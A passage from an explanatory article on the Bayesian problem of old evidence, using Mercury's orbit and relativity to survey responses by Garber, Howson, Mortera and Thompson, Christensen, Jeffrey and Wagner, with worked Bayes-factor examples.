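Eva and Hartmann assume only that T is more probable given A than given not-A, which is equivalent to assuming that learning A would support T. They reject an earlier condition of John Earman's because it comes close to assuming what it was supposed to explain, but their own assumption seems open to the same objection. Their assumption also doesn't settle how much more confident of A a physicist should become. Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, argues that Hartmann and Fitelson's solution and a similar one by Sprenger are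 either unsound or poorly motivated.

### Reasoning as if the fact were unknown

None of this explains why Mercury's orbit is still evidence today. A natural answer is that learning E would raise the credence in T for someone who didn't already know E. Garber accepts some version of this answer for the present-day problem, but notes that it can't explain why Einstein's confidence actually rose in 1915.

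It is hard to say what credences a person would have if they did not know E. Ellery Eells objected that there may be no definite answer. Without E, perhaps nobody would have thought of the theory, and in some cases knowing E might have saved the person's life. Howson once defended the counterfactual approach but now rejects it, partly because E may be too closely connected to a person's other knowledge to remove without changing that knowledge too.

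Imaging doesn't provide these credences, although it is the standard model of subjunctive supposition. If a physicist images on "nobody ever measured Mercury's orbit", the nearest worlds are presumably ones where the planet moves just as it does now, so she remains certain of E.

In *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, Fleisher looks for a solution in the idea that a person's beliefs come in separate fragments. Someone could then be certain of E in one fragment but not in another.

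Howson's present solution relies on an objective Bayesian view, in which a probability relates a proposition to a stated body of information instead of describing anyone's current credence. We can leave E out of that information. Relativity then makes the observed advance practically certain. Newton's theory, with only the known planets, gets the advance wrong by nine times the astronomers' margin of error, so it makes the observation extremely improbable. The Bayes factor is so large that the exact prior for relativity hardly matters, as long as it isn't tiny. Howson admits that attempts to find objective priors have often failed, and he settles for roughly specified priors.

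Mortera and Thompson go further and deny that there was ever a problem. They read P(E | T) as how likely E *would* be if T were true. Even after John has won a lottery, we can say that his win was unlikely if the lottery was fair. Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, also says Glymour made an elementary error. For Mercury, Mortera and Thompson cite a 1992 calculation that gives relativity a Bayes factor of about 30 over Newton's theory.

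The lottery example works because the number of tickets determines the probability. Newton's theory alone doesn't determine a probability for E. If we suppose the theory is true and keep only the known planets, there should be no unexplained advance. If we keep the observed orbit instead, we have to add something like Vulcan, and E is certain. The subjunctive reading therefore needs a judgment about what to hold fixed, much as imaging does. Whatever number we choose isn't the conditional credence of someone who is certain of E, because that credence has to be 1.

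#### Treating the theory as if it had always been there

According to the LessWrong wiki's article *problem of old evidence*, Bayesians typically pretend that all the hypotheses were present from the beginning, so that they can test each one against all the evidence. A physicist who first hears of relativity in 1915 would therefore choose a credence for it without taking Mercury's orbit into account, and then condition on E. With a prior of 0.1 and a Bayes factor of 30, she gets 0.77 again.

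She should count the orbit only once. If she gives the theory 0.77 because it explains Mercury's orbit so well, and then multiplies the odds by 30, her credence rises to 0.99. This is the same mistake as counting a witness's testimony again when someone else repeats it. Conditioning doesn't prevent the mistake, because it is a rule for revising her credence in a theory she has already considered, and doesn't determine what credence she should give a theory when she first thinks of it.

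### Measures of support

Another way to explain why the orbit is still evidence is to replace the usual measure of support, P(T | E) − P(T), which shrinks to zero as E becomes certain. Christensen (1999) discusses this approach. One alternative is P(T | E) − P(T | not-E). For the physicist who was 99% sure of E and gave T a credence of 0.1, the usual measure is only 0.001. The alternative is 0.101, because T implies E and P(T | not-E) is therefore 0. If Jeffrey's rule then raises her credence in E to 0.999, the alternative stays at 0.101, since the rule leaves both conditional credences unchanged. But it is undefined once E is completely certain, because P(T | not-E) is then undefined.

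The Bayes factor is another candidate, provided we don't calculate it from the credences of someone who already knows E. Howson shows that a large factor isn't enough to make a theory credible. To adapt his example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin 100 times. One hypothesis is that the coin had to land in the observed sequence and that the moon is mostly green cheese. The sequence has probability 1 on this hypothesis and 1/2^100 if the coin is fair, so the Bayes factor is 2^100. Still, nobody should believe the hypothesis, because its prior probability is zero or close to it.

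### Conditioning without the definition of evidence

Conditioning is a rule for how a person should revise their credences after learning E. This rule is separate from the definition of support on which E supports T only if P(T | E) is higher than P(T). Glymour's argument is a strong reason to reject that definition when P stands for current credences, but someone who rejects it can still condition whenever they learn something.

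However, the rule covers the discovery that T implies E only if we let people be uncertain of logical truths, and it provides no way to make room for a new theory. Jeffrey later devised reparation, a different method of revision for newly explained facts. Wagner extended it in the late 1990s to uncertain evidence and to explanations that are only probable. Wagner's *Old Evidence and New Explanation III* extends the analysis to a theory that bears on a possibly endless series of evidence propositions, and concludes that no approach like Garber's can reproduce the results.

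Making conditioning respond to E a second time would not fill either gap. A physicist could then become nearly certain of relativity just by recalling Mercury's orbit a few times.
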